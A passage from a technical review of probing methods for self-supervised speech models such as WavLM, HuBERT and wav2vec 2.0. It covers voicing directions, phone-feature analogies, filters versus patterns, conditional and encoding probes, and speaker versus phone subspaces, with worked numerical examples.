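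A useful control is to fit probes for many random splits of the phones into two groups, with the same group sizes as voiced and voiceless. If the voicing probe scores higher than nearly all of these, the voiced phones have something in common in the activations. The control doesn't show what that is, because many voiced phones are also vowels or nasals.

### Testing on phones left out of training

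A stricter test is to fit the probe on [p], [b], [t] and [d] and then apply it to [k] and [g]. If the model represents only phone identities, the training phones provide no information about which of the two new ones is voiced, and the probe ranks them correctly half the time. If voicing is a shared vector v, then

m_b − m_p = m_d − m_t = m_g − m_k = v

The fitted probe scores [b] two points above [p], so w·v = 2, and it must also score [g] two points above [k]. The test should compare the scores of [g] and [k] rather than count correct labels, because the tongue position the two sounds share could put both on the same side of the boundary.

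A single pair is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time. English has eight pairs of consonants that differ only in voicing, such as [f] and [v], or [s] and [z]. Leaving out each pair in turn gives eight tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing all eight by luck would be 1 in 256, but they aren't quite independent because they share most of their training phones.

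Neuroscientists call this measure cross-condition generalisation performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains it with red and blue triangles and circles. Researchers train a decoder to distinguish triangles from circles using only the red ones, then test it on the blue ones. The decoder succeeds if the responses to the four stimuli form a square, with shape varying in one direction and colour in the other.

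Passing the test shows that the pairs share a direction, but not that the direction represents voicing. English speakers often aspirate [p], [t] and [k], so a probe fitted on these consonants and their voiced counterparts may detect aspiration instead. Testing the probe on [s] and [z], which don't differ in aspiration, would help distinguish the two properties. Researchers should also run the test on a spectrogram, because voiced sounds share low-frequency energy even before a model processes them.

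### Why probe weights can point the wrong way

Even when a voicing direction exists, the probe's weights usually don't point along it. A model with only two units is enough to show this:

x₁ = z + n + e₁

x₂ = n + e₂

Here z is +1 for voiced frames and −1 for unvoiced ones, n is noise with a variance of 4 that affects both units, and e₁ and e₂ are separate noises, each with a variance of 0.1. Only unit 1 responds to voicing. The mean activation is (1, 0) for voiced frames and (−1, 0) for unvoiced ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0).

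Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, uses different weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the formula as

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. In this example Σ has 4.1 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Its inverse is proportional to a matrix with 4.1 on the diagonal and −4 elsewhere, so w is proportional to (4.1, −4), or about (1, −0.98).

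The classifier subtracts unit 2, which cancels the shared noise and raises accuracy from 69% with unit 1 alone to 99%. Unit 2 contains no information about voicing by itself, but someone who interpreted the weights as a map of voicing would conclude that it represents voicing almost as strongly as unit 1, with the opposite sign.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives almost the same example for brain recordings, with the heartbeat as the shared noise. In another of its examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. The uninformative channel's correlation with the class label is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the weighted sum. The paper concludes that non-zero weights on two channels show only that the signal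 is present in at least one of them.

They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears across the channels a pattern. For a single attribute, a filter w can be converted to a pattern a with

a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes included. In the two-unit example, Σₓ has rows (5.1, 4) and (4, 4.1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.98) gives about (1.2, 0), which recovers the direction of the difference of means. Filter and pattern point the same way if the units are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels, and there is no reason to expect speech-model activations to be different.

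### Difference of means, classifier normals and regression weights

Researchers on image models met the same problem with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes how to compute one. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of examples that show a concept, such as stripes, from those of random examples. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. It varies with the choice of random examples and with the training of the classifier.

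Kim and colleagues used these vectors to test whether a concept influences a model's output. They took inputs from one output class, such as photographs of zebras for the concept of stripes, and checked for each input whether a small step along the vector v would raise the output f for that class. It does if ∇f(h)·v is positive, and the score is the share of inputs for which it is. A wrong direction can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. Suppose the later layers in the two-unit example use only unit 2, so the gradient is (0, 1). Its product with the difference of means is 0, which correctly indicates that voicing has no influence. Its product with the classifier normal is −0.98 for every frame, which would wrongly suggest that voicing always lowers the output.

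Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the difference of means with the classifier normal on images where they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped body parts on cartoon birds. For each image, they used the change in activations from adding the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image model, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier normal separated the classes better.

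Their definition of the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept, so it favours the difference of means. The definition is still sensible for studying how the activations change when the concept is added. A researcher who only wants to detect the concept should prefer the classifier.

For a numerical attribute such as pitch, the counterpart of the difference of means is the slope of each unit on the attribute:

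slope = Cov(activation, attribute) / Var(attribute)

Ordinary regression weights, which predict the attribute from the activations, have the same problem as classifier weights. In the two-unit example they again point along (1, −0.98). With ridge regression and a penalty α of four times the number of examples, the weights point along (1, −0.49), and with a very large penalty their direction approaches (1, 0). The supposed voicing direction would depend on a setting that researchers usually choose for accuracy.

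| Vector | Question it answers | Two-unit example |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means, or slopes | How do the activations change with the attribute? | (1, 0) |
| classifier normal | Which weighted sum best separates the classes? | (1, −0.98) |
| regression weights, no penalty | Which weighted sum best predicts the value? | (1, −0.98) |
| regression weights, ridge penalty | The same, with large weights discouraged | between (1, −0.98) and (1, 0) |

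*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that a penalty can give an informative unit a weight of zero if the other units are sufficient for prediction. It suggests interpreting only a model's accuracy, not its weights. This is safer, but accuracy alone doesn't show which direction corresponds to the attribute.

The difference of means has a weakness too, because it includes everything that differs between the two groups on average. All English nasals are voiced, so voiced consonants are more nasal on average than voiceless ones, and the voicing vector will include some nasality. Using matched pairs such as [b] and [p] avoids this problem but leaves fewer phones to average over.

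### Arithmetic with phones

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features that people can interpret as directions in their activation space. Applied strictly to phones, it says that the average activation of a phone is a sum:

m_phone = common part + one vector for each of its features

If that is true, [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] are the same voicing vector, so [b] = [d] − [t] + [p]. This resembles the well-known finding that, with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives approximately "queen".

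Choi and colleagues tested such analogies on the 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They used the PanPhon feature table to find sets of four phones in which the first two differ by exactly the same features as the last two. Each pair can differ in several features. They found 236 sets for TIMIT and 468 for VoxAngeles, a collection of recordings in 95 languages other than English. Each phone's vector is the average activation over its frames.

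For each set, Choi and colleagues drew 1,000 random examples of each phone and calculated three average cosine similarities:

- between an example of [b] and [d] − [t] + [p]
- between two examples of [b] from different utterances
- between an example of [b] and an example of some other phone

An analogy succeeds if the result of the arithmetic is more similar to the target [b] than a random other phone is, but less similar than another [b] is. The 99% confidence intervals for these similarities must not overlap. The table shows the share of sets that succeed at each speech model's best layer.

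| Input | TIMIT | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

On TIMIT, HuBERT and WavLM did best at their last layer, and wav2vec 2.0 did best in its middle layers. About two thirds of the sets for the 95 languages contain at least one phone missing from TIMIT's English inventory. WavLM did as well on them as on English, although it was trained only on English speech. HuBERT's success rate fell by half. The two models differ in training audio and objectives, and Choi and colleagues say their results can't isolate the cause.

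### How demanding the success criterion is

Comparing the result with a random other phone is a rather weak test, because the calculation starts from phones that already resemble the target. Suppose any two different stops have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while [b] has an average similarity of 0.2 to all other phones. In this space [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] are at right angles, so there is no common voicing direction. But the similarity between [b] and [d] − [t] + [p] is

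(0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6) / √(3 − 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.45

This is well above 0.2, so the analogy succeeds only because all four phones are stops. A better test is whether the result of the arithmetic is closer to [b] than [p] and [d] are. In this example it isn't, since 0.45 is less than 0.6. Researchers should run that comparison on phone averages, because adding three single examples also adds their noise.

The comparison with MFCCs also depends on how Choi and colleagues cut up the audio. The 19% comes from processing the whole recording and then averaging the frames of each phone. When they cut out each phone first and computed MFCCs from the clip, the success rate rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on the 95 languages. They suspect the difference comes from how the calculation scales loudness. The 50% is higher than HuBERT's 45% and wav2vec 2.0's 39%, so only WavLM clearly beats the best spectral baseline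 on the 95 languages. MFCC similarities are also bunched near 1, and the criterion depends only on their order, so very small margins can count as successes.

An alternative measure, the pairing consistency score, tests for a shared direction more directly by measuring whether differences between matching pairs of phones, such as [b] − [p] and [d] − [t], are more similar than differences between pairs with shuffled partners. It is the area under the ROC curve, so guessing gives 0.5. The speech models again scored higher than the spectral features, which supports the claim of common directions. But the best layer was usually in the middle, and scores varied much less across layers, so the last layer's large advantage depends on the metric. The pairing score also used far less data, since only 36 of the 236 sets were usable on TIMIT and 112 of the 468 on VoxAngeles.

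Neither comparison includes an untrained network. The sets overlap heavily, since the 236 for TIMIT come from just 43 phones. This makes the success rates less precise than they would be if the sets were independent.

### Resynthesising speech with scaled vectors

Choi and colleagues then tested how the vectors change the sound. They trained a vocoder, a network that produces audio, to reconstruct recordings from WavLM's last layer. For each of eight features, they computed a vector as the difference of means on one part of the data, using only vowels for vowel features and only consonants for consonant features. In 3,000 utterances from the rest of the data, they added λ times the vector to every frame of one phone, with λ chosen at random between −5 and 5. A λ of 1 adds the average difference between phones with and without the feature. The centre of gravity in the table is the spectral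 centroid.

| Vector | Measurement | Expected change as λ rises |
|---|---|---|
| high | first formant | falls |
| low | first formant | rises |
| back | second formant | falls |
| round | second formant | falls |
| nasal | bandwidth of the first formant | falls |
| sonorant | harmonics-to-noise ratio | rises |
| strident | centre of gravity | rises |
| voice | centre of gravity | falls |

All eight measurements changed in the expected direction on TIMIT, and the results on VoxAngeles were nearly identical. The measurements changed gradually with λ, though not always in proportion to it, and levelled off when a sound already had the property, as when a sonorant was made more sonorant. Reconstruction with λ = 0 left the measurements close to those of the original recordings. Vectors computed from MFCCs, with a vocoder trained for them, had little or no consistent effect.

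The nasality result is hard to interpret because Choi and colleagues list a narrower first formant as the expected effect but also explain that nasal sounds have a broader one. The voicing result isn't specific to voicing, because anything that weakens high frequencies lowers the centre of gravity. Their example spectrograms are better evidence. Adding the voicing vector to a [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier, until the vibration filled the closure before the release, and subtracting the vector delayed it.

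Some vectors changed more than their names suggest. The strident vector added noise above 4 kHz to a [b] but also removed its burst. The rounding vector lowered the formants of "ee", even though English has no rounded front vowels. English rounded vowels are mostly back vowels, and rounding and backness both lower the second formant. The vector affected the first formant least on TIMIT and the third formant least on VoxAngeles, which matches how rounded and unrounded vowels differ in each dataset. The vector therefore seems to capture how rounded vowels differ from other vowels in a particular corpus, which isn't quite the same as lip rounding.

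Measuring every vector's effect on every acoustic property would show how specific the vectors are. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the activations at all. Choi and colleagues point out that they used only one vocoder, and the smooth transitions may come partly from it. A vocoder trained to produce natural speech might turn an unusual activation into the nearest plausible sound.

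### Similar vectors and overlapping labels

Of the eight vectors, those for "high" and "low" point in nearly opposite directions, while those for "nasal", "sonorant" and "voice" have positive cosines with each other. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the space captures phonological relationships, but much of the pattern could come from the labels alone.

To see why, go back to the model in which phones have nothing in common and their averages are equally long and at right angles. If every phone counts equally, the difference-of-means vector for a feature is proportional to

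Σ (f_i − f̄) m_i

where f_i is 1 if phone i has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and f̄ is the average of the f_i. The cosine between two such vectors is then exactly the correlation between the two columns of labels. Of the 24 English consonants, 15 are voiced, and 7 of those are sonorants. None of the voiceless ones are sonorants. This gives a cosine of 0.50 between "voice" and "sonorant" in a model that represents neither.

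If a third of the vowels are high, a third mid and a third low, the correlation between the labels "high" and "low" is −0.5. The cosine between their directions is also −0.5 if the model has no scale of vowel height. If it has one, with mid vowels halfway between the others, the cosine is −1. A cosine is therefore informative only if it differs from the correlation between the labels.

Results from single pairs of phones are another reason for caution. Choi and colleagues computed each feature vector from one pair of phones and compared it with the vector from the full dataset. The cosine was only about 0.5, even with hundreds of examples of each phone, whereas 256 random examples on each side from all phones gave a cosine close to 1. At 0.5, only a quarter of the pair vector's squared length lies along the full vector. They attribute the low cosine to pairs that differ in several features,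 because they tried all pairs rather than only matched ones such as [b] and [p]. Repeating the comparison on matched pairs would show whether the voicing difference is the same vector across pairs.

### Separate directions for neighbouring phones

So far, the voicing direction has referred to the phone being spoken. In a follow-up, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, asked whether one frame also contains the features of the phones around it. They took the central frame of each phone and computed separate difference-of-means vectors for the current phone and its neighbours:

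v_now = mean over frames where the current phone is voiced − mean where it is unvoiced

v_before = mean over frames where the previous phone is voiced − mean where it is unvoiced

If the model used the same vector for voicing in the current phone and in a neighbouring one, a frame could show that something nearby was voiced but not which phone it was. In WavLM's last layer, vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles to each other. This pattern extended to two phones on either side, with shorter vectors at greater distances. Some analogies about immediately neighbouring phones also succeeded, mainly in later layers, but almost none did for phones two places away.

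The weight vector of an ordinary voicing probe can mix several directions that are separate in the model. One phone's voicing helps predict the next phone's, because English clusters such as the [ts] in "cats" tend to be voiced or voiceless throughout. A probe trained to predict the current phone's voicing can therefore give weight to v_before as well as v_now.

The follow-up also argues that the model tracks phone boundaries instead of using a fixed window of time. At the average boundary, the similarity to v_now overtakes the similarity to the vector for the next phone exactly where TIMIT's annotators placed the boundary. This gives the claim only limited support, because a fixed window could produce a similar result. Both vectors come from the centres of phones, and the midpoint between two centres is close to the boundary whenever the phones are about equally long. Plots for whole utterances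 show step-like changes that often line up with phone boundaries, which is harder to explain with a fixed window. Comparing boundaries after long and short phones would settle the question, because a fixed window would misplace the crossover when the lengths differ.

### Using the vectors to find and name phones

If the vectors are reliable, it should be possible to transcribe speech with them. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, built such a system on WavLM's last layer. For each value of each PanPhon feature, such as "voice +", they subtract the average of all other phones from the average of the phones with that value. They then project every frame r onto the resulting vector v and rescale the result:

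activation = 4 (r·v − midpoint) / distance

The midpoint and distance are measured between the projected averages of the two groups, so an average phone with the feature gets +2 and an average phone without it gets −2. The system names a phone by finding the PanPhon entry that best matches these activations, and it places boundaries where the activations change abruptly. It also uses a spectrogram and a regression that estimates the previous phone's features from the current frame, an idea taken from the follow-up study.

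The main comparison was between the mapping, which has 47,000 parameters, and networks built on the same WavLM with all of its roughly 316 million weights fine-tuned on TIMIT. The scores below are R-values for boundaries (higher is better) and feature-based error rates for recognition (lower is better).

| System | Boundaries, TIMIT | Boundaries, other corpora | Recognition error, TIMIT | Recognition error, multilingual |
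|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological mapping | 80.0 | 72.0 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| Fine-tuned, one label per frame | 89.6 | 69.2 | 8.7 | 34.2 |
| Fine-tuned on phone sequences | 70.6 | 61.9 | 7.2 | 22.0 |

The mapping is clearly worse at recognising English phones but slightly better on average at finding boundaries in unfamiliar recordings. It needs very little data, since its scores barely fell when Bharadwaj and colleagues used 18 utterances instead of 4,620. When human annotators supplied the boundaries, its recognition error on TIMIT fell to 11.1, so about half of its error came from mistakes in finding boundaries.

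These results fit the difference between patterns and filters. A difference of means describes how an attribute appears in the activations, but it doesn't cancel noise, so it should be a poor way to detect the attribute. The competing systems also changed WavLM itself, though, so the difference between patterns and filters may not be the main reason for their lead on TIMIT. A linear classifier for each feature, trained on the unchanged activations, would be a cleaner comparison.

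Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran something close to a test of the system on phones left out of training. They computed the vectors from English, then divided the phones in VoxAngeles into those that occur in TIMIT and those that don't. With annotated boundaries, the error was 6.4 for familiar phones and 9.4 for new ones. They describe the new phones as recognised "nearly as well", although the error is almost 50% higher.

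The error rate gives partial credit for similar phones, so a system can score fairly well on a new phone by choosing a familiar one that shares most of its features. The missing baseline is the error of a system that can answer only with TIMIT phones. If that error were much higher than 9.4, the difference would be good evidence that the feature vectors combine correctly in sounds other than those they came from.

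### Alternatives to one direction per category

A voicing probe might succeed because the model has one voicing direction, but the model could also arrange the same information in other ways. For example, it might represent a graded quantity, such as how early the vocal folds start to vibrate, instead of a two-valued category. Resynthesis suggests this, but the vocoder could have supplied the intermediate sounds. A more direct test would measure when vibration begins in recordings of [b] alone and correlate those times with the recordings' projections onto the voicing vector. A purely two-valued representation would give no correlation.

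An attribute can also take up several dimensions. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates this with points on a ring. A linear classifier learns to separate the top from the bottom on the left half of the ring and is then tested on the right half. If the ring is flat, the classifier works there too. If the ring bends through more dimensions, performance drops, even though a new classifier could separate the points.

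Voicing could behave the same way if the model represents it in different directions for stops and fricatives. A probe trained on both would combine the two directions and score well, while a probe trained only on stops would do badly on fricatives. The average vector would then mix the two distinctions and describe neither accurately. Reporting results separately for each group of consonants would reveal this problem, which a single success rate over hundreds of analogies can hide.

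The direction may also be real but only partly match the phonetician's category. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used only PanPhon, they couldn't tell whether their vectors track a phonological feature or just a consistent phonetic difference. English is poorly suited to separating voicing from aspiration, because the two distinctions usually coincide at the start of a word. Thai has [b], a plain [p] and an aspirated [p]. A direction for voicing should group the two kinds of [p] together, while one for aspiration should group the plain [p] with [b]. Bharadwaj and colleagues already have suitable recordings, since one of their test corpora is Thai speech with marked phone boundaries.

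## Separating attributes that overlap

Named attributes are correlated in speech. Women's voices are higher than men's on average, stressed vowels are longer than unstressed ones, and in some corpora all the angry recordings come from a few actors. A probe for one attribute may therefore succeed by detecting another. Conditional probing and the encoding probe deal with this by putting the competing attributes into the same regression. Geometric studies instead test whether two attributes correspond to different directions in the activations.

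### A pitch probe that detects only gender

In the corpus that Chiu and colleagues use, the labels "high", "normal" and "low" pitch depend on the distribution over the whole dataset, so men and women share the same cut-offs. Suppose 900 recordings divide up like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 270 | 150 | 30 |
| Women | 30 | 150 | 270 |

A probe that always predicts the same pitch level is right 33% of the time. If the activations contain the speaker's gender and nothing else about pitch, a probe can predict "low" for every man and "high" for every woman, and be right on 540 of the 900 recordings, or 60%. Conversely, a probe with access only to the pitch level could identify gender in 77% of recordings, guessing whenever the level was "normal".

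Scoring the probe separately on men and women is an easy first check. A probe that always answers "low" is right for 60% of the men, so a pitch probe has to beat 60% within each group rather than 33%.

Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, found this kind of overlap in layer 6 of WavLM-Large. They split the activations into a content part, which changes from frame to frame, and a speaker part, which is constant for each person. The speaker parts vary most along one direction, which correlated with average pitch, gender and jitter (R² or Cohen's kappa above 0.58 for all three). These correlations don't establish whether the direction represents pitch, gender or something underlying both, such as vocal fold length.

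When the researchers moved recordings along this direction and resynthesised them, average pitch ranged from about 100 to 250 Hz, and large shifts also changed the gender they heard. Moving along a direction in the content part changed pitch over a similar range without changing the gender they heard. WavLM-Large seems to have one pitch direction that is mixed with gender and another that is much less so, though the researchers judged gender by ear.

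### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure how much the activations add to a baseline B, which in the pitch example would be the speaker's gender. They train two probes. One receives the baseline joined to the activation h, and the other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros:

conditional score = performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

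If performance is minus the cross-entropy, the score estimates a conditional form of V-information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

T is the attribute and R is the activations. In the pitch example, the label has an entropy of 1.58 bits, which falls to 1.23 bits once gender is known. If the activations contain only gender, the second term is also 1.23 bits and the conditional score is 0, even though an ordinary probe reaches 60% accuracy. If the probe given both gender and the activations has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, the activations add 0.83 bits of information about pitch.

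A more common method is to train one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtract the scores. This can give a very wrong result when the activations contain information the baseline lacks. Suppose they contain only how many pitch levels a voice is above or below the most common level for the speaker's gender. A low-pitched man gets 0, a normal one +1 and a high-pitched one +2, while a high-pitched woman gets 0, a normal one −1 and a low-pitched one −2. Of the 540 recordings with a 0, half are low and half are high, so a linear probe on this number alone gains about 0.03 bits. Gender alone gives 0.35 bits, so the difference is −0.32. But gender and the number together determine the pitch level exactly, so the conditional score is the full 1.23 bits.

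Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on text models, using each word's context-free vector as the baseline. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the first layer's lead therefore came from preserving information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suggested when selectivity and accuracy ranked the two layers differently. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer text model, the later layers lost only the part-of-speech information that was already available in the word vectors. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for names and sentiment.

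For speech, the choice of baseline changes what a pitch probe measures. Conditioning on gender still lets the probe use age or the identity of individual speakers. Conditioning on speaker identity removes each person's usual pitch, so the probe measures something close to relative pitch. It also requires the same speakers in the training and test data, because the baseline probe has no weights for a new speaker. In either case, the method controls only for overlap with the labelled attributes included in the baseline.

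### Predicting the activations from the attributes

A conditional score still concerns one attribute at a time. It can't show whether the activations vary more with the speaker or with the phone. The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues addresses this by reversing the regression. For each frame, they join five sets of attributes into one vector y and predict the whole activation:

predicted activation = Wy + b

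Ridge regression fits W and b, as it does in a decoding probe for a numerical attribute, but here it sums the squared errors over every number in the activation.

| Attribute set | Contents | Numbers per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | pitch, loudness, formants and other eGeMAPS measurements | 25 |
| Phonetics | probability of each phone, estimated by another network | one per phone |
| Speaker | which person is talking | 251 |
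| Syntax | part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's tree, position, sentence length | one per category, plus four measurements |
| Words | a fastText vector for the current word | 100 |

The score is the unexplained variance on held-out frames, or 1 − R².

Next, they remove one set, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the unexplained share is 0.40 with all five sets, 0.52 without phonetics and 0.43 without the speaker. Then 12% of the total variance can be explained only by phonetics, and 3% only by the speaker. Both figures are shares of the same total, unlike decoding accuracies.

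Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of English audiobooks. Resampling the frames ten more times hardly changed the differences between scores. Removing a set also shortens the input, so they repeated the experiment, shuffling the set's values across frames instead of removing them. The curves were almost the same.

### Easy to decode, but a small share

The two decoding accuracies that motivated the method, 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for phones, come from different layers of wav2vec 2.0:

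| Layer | Speaker, decoding accuracy | Phone, decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

At layer 9, phones are easier to decode than speakers. Layer 12 is therefore the strictest test of the claim that decoding and encoding disagree. In the encoding probe, acoustics contributed more than speaker identity at every layer, including layer 12. Phonetics also contributed more than speaker identity. Decoding and encoding do disagree, but comparing the two best layers exaggerates how strongly decoding favours speakers overall.

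Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech further reduced the speaker's contribution in the upper layers and increased the contribution of phonetics. Fine-tuning it to identify speakers had the opposite effect. In the speaker-identification model, from about layer 7 upwards, removing the speaker left nearly all the variance unexplained, while removing acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference. A decoding probe still recovered phones from the top layers with above-baseline accuracy.

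This exception may hold only for speakers the model was trained on. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the speaker-identification model on the same 100 hours used for the encoding probe, so it had learned to separate exactly the 251 people in the speaker set. A second speaker-identification model, fine-tuned by other researchers on a different corpus, looked much like the original wav2vec 2.0. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or a different fine-tuning procedure could explain this. Testing their model on speakers it had not learned would help distinguish these explanations.

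### What the encoding probe leaves out

The rise in unexplained variance when a set is removed measures only what that set contributes beyond the others. Suppose one activation value is exactly the pitch of the voice, and speaker identity accounts for 88% of the variation in pitch, as in the earlier example with two speakers. Removing the speaker set leaves the unexplained variance at 0, because the acoustic set still contains pitch. Removing the acoustic set instead raises it to 0.12, and removing both raises it to 1. The shared 88% is therefore not counted toward either set. Speaker identity may contribute little in wav2vec 2.0 partly because pitch and formants already account for much of what distinguishes voices.

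Shen and colleagues checked for overlap by predicting the speaker from the acoustic values of single frames. Accuracy was 6.1%, and they conclude that these values contain almost no speaker characteristics. But identifying one of 251 speakers from a fraction of a second is hard even if the speaker accounts for most of the variation in pitch. They also removed two sets together, which measures overlap better. The shared part is the joint rise minus the two separate rises, or 1 − 0.12 − 0 = 0.88 in the example.

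Larger attribute sets also have an advantage. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100-number word vectors to 25 numbers, the size of the acoustic set, the vectors' contribution fell to 57% of its original value, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. Ranking words against acoustics is therefore risky, and Shen and colleagues put more trust in comparing the same set across models. Size can't explain why the speaker set ranks below the acoustic set, because the speaker set has ten times as many columns. A more relevant limit is that those columns can add only one fixed vector per person, so they miss anything particular to how someone says [s].

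Phone probabilities predicted the activations better than a single phone label per frame, probably because they also reflect sounds that fall between phones. For grammar, removing the word vectors worsened the predictions more than removing the syntactic set did, in both speech and text models, but removing the syntactic set always worsened them too. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence of syntactic information beyond the words. The evidence is less clear for speech models, because the syntactic set includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, which a model could track without any grammar.

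### Speaker directions and phone directions

The encoding probe measures how much of the variation an attribute accounts for, but not whether two attributes are encoded along the same directions. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) expected speakers and phones to be encoded along different directions, because the two vary independently (anyone can say any phone). They studied three recurrent networks that learn to predict upcoming speech.

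They averaged the activations of each of 40 speakers and, separately, of each of 39 phones. Principal component analysis of the speaker averages then gave the directions along which speakers differ most, which together span a speaker subspace. The phone averages gave a phone subspace in the same way. To compare two directions u and v of length one, they calculated

similarity = |u·v|

which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones.

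In the largest network, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of 0.13 to their closest phone directions. The highest was 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. Low similarities are expected because the activations have 512 dimensions, where almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. A random direction would have a similarity of about 0.11 to the closest of 39 perpendicular directions, so the speaker directions overlap with the phone directions about as much as unrelated directions would.

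Liu and colleagues also averaged the activations for every combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 directions along which these averages varied most, ten matched only phone directions, and only the last matched a speaker direction alone. Phones therefore accounted for far more of the variation, even though there were about as many speakers as phones. This agrees with the encoding probe's result in a different kind of model. The remaining two directions separated men from women but also kept the phones in a consistent order, so gender and phonetic information shared some of the strongest directions even in a model with nearly perpendicular subspaces.

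As a further test, they removed the speaker directions from the activations. A speaker probe's error rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while a phone probe's error hardly changed (25.2% to 25.4%).

### Comparison with untrained networks

Mohamed and colleagues extended the analysis to five Transformer models, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, and replaced the table of similarities with a single number. They remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the strongest, and record how much of the variance between phone averages remains. If λ_i is the share of speaker variance along direction i, and r_i is the share of phone variance left after removing the first i directions, their measure is

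cumulative residual variance = Σ λ_i r_i

Suppose two speaker directions account for 60% and 40% of the speaker variance. If 95% of the phone variance remains after removing the first direction and 90% after removing both, the measure is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93. A value of 1 means the speaker and phone subspaces are perpendicular.

The trained models all had high values, but again, unrelated directions would too. In 768 dimensions, removing 40 random directions removes only about 5% of the phone variance on average, so the measure would stay above 0.95. The comparison with untrained networks is more informative. In an untrained version of the recurrent network, the two strongest speaker directions were closely aligned with the two strongest phone directions, and the measure was clearly lower. Training seems to remove this initial overlap. In an untrained HuBERT, however, the measure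 was already fairly high in the last layers, so training explains less of the high value there.

Mohamed and colleagues use the same formula to measure isotropy, which is how evenly the averages spread over the available directions. They remove the phone directions from the phone averages themselves. If all the phone variance lies along one direction, nothing remains after the first step and the result is 0. If the variance spreads evenly over 38 directions, the result is 0.49.

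Layers with more evenly spread phone averages gave higher phone probe accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.90 within each trained model. Phone accuracy correlated less strongly with the separation of speakers from phones, at 0.54 to 0.78 in the Transformer models. Neither measure reliably predicted speaker accuracy. Neighbouring layers are similar, so these correlations rest on fewer independent cases than there are layers. The link between spread and accuracy is also unsurprising, since a linear probe can more easily separate phones that differ along many directions.

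Fine-tuning may explain the low speaker accuracy that Mohamed and colleagues found in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, discussed earlier. They call their model "base-960h", a name that Shen and colleagues list for the version fine-tuned on transcripts. If Mohamed and colleagues used that version, speech recognition training probably made speakers harder to identify. Shen and colleagues found their best speaker accuracy at the last layer of the model without fine-tuning.

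### Tone, and the language of the recordings

If independence keeps attributes apart, tone should be separate from both speakers and phones. Gubian and colleagues tested this on their four wav2vec 2.0 models, using recordings in the four training languages and Thai. Speakers and phones were largely separate whatever the training or test language. Tones and speakers were also largely separate, but somewhat less so, and the advantage over an untrained network was smaller. This is consistent with pitch signalling both tone and speaker identity. Tones and speakers were most separate when a model was trained on a tonal language and tested on recordings in that language.

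The separation of tones from phones depended mainly on the test language and was highest for Mandarin, followed by Vietnamese and then Thai. Gubian and colleagues compared this separation with how strongly tones and phones depend on each other in the recordings. They measured that dependence with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for independent labels and 1 if each determines the other.

| Part of the syllable | Mandarin | Vietnamese | Thai |
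|---|---|---|---|
| First consonant | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Vowel | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| Final consonant | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.179 |

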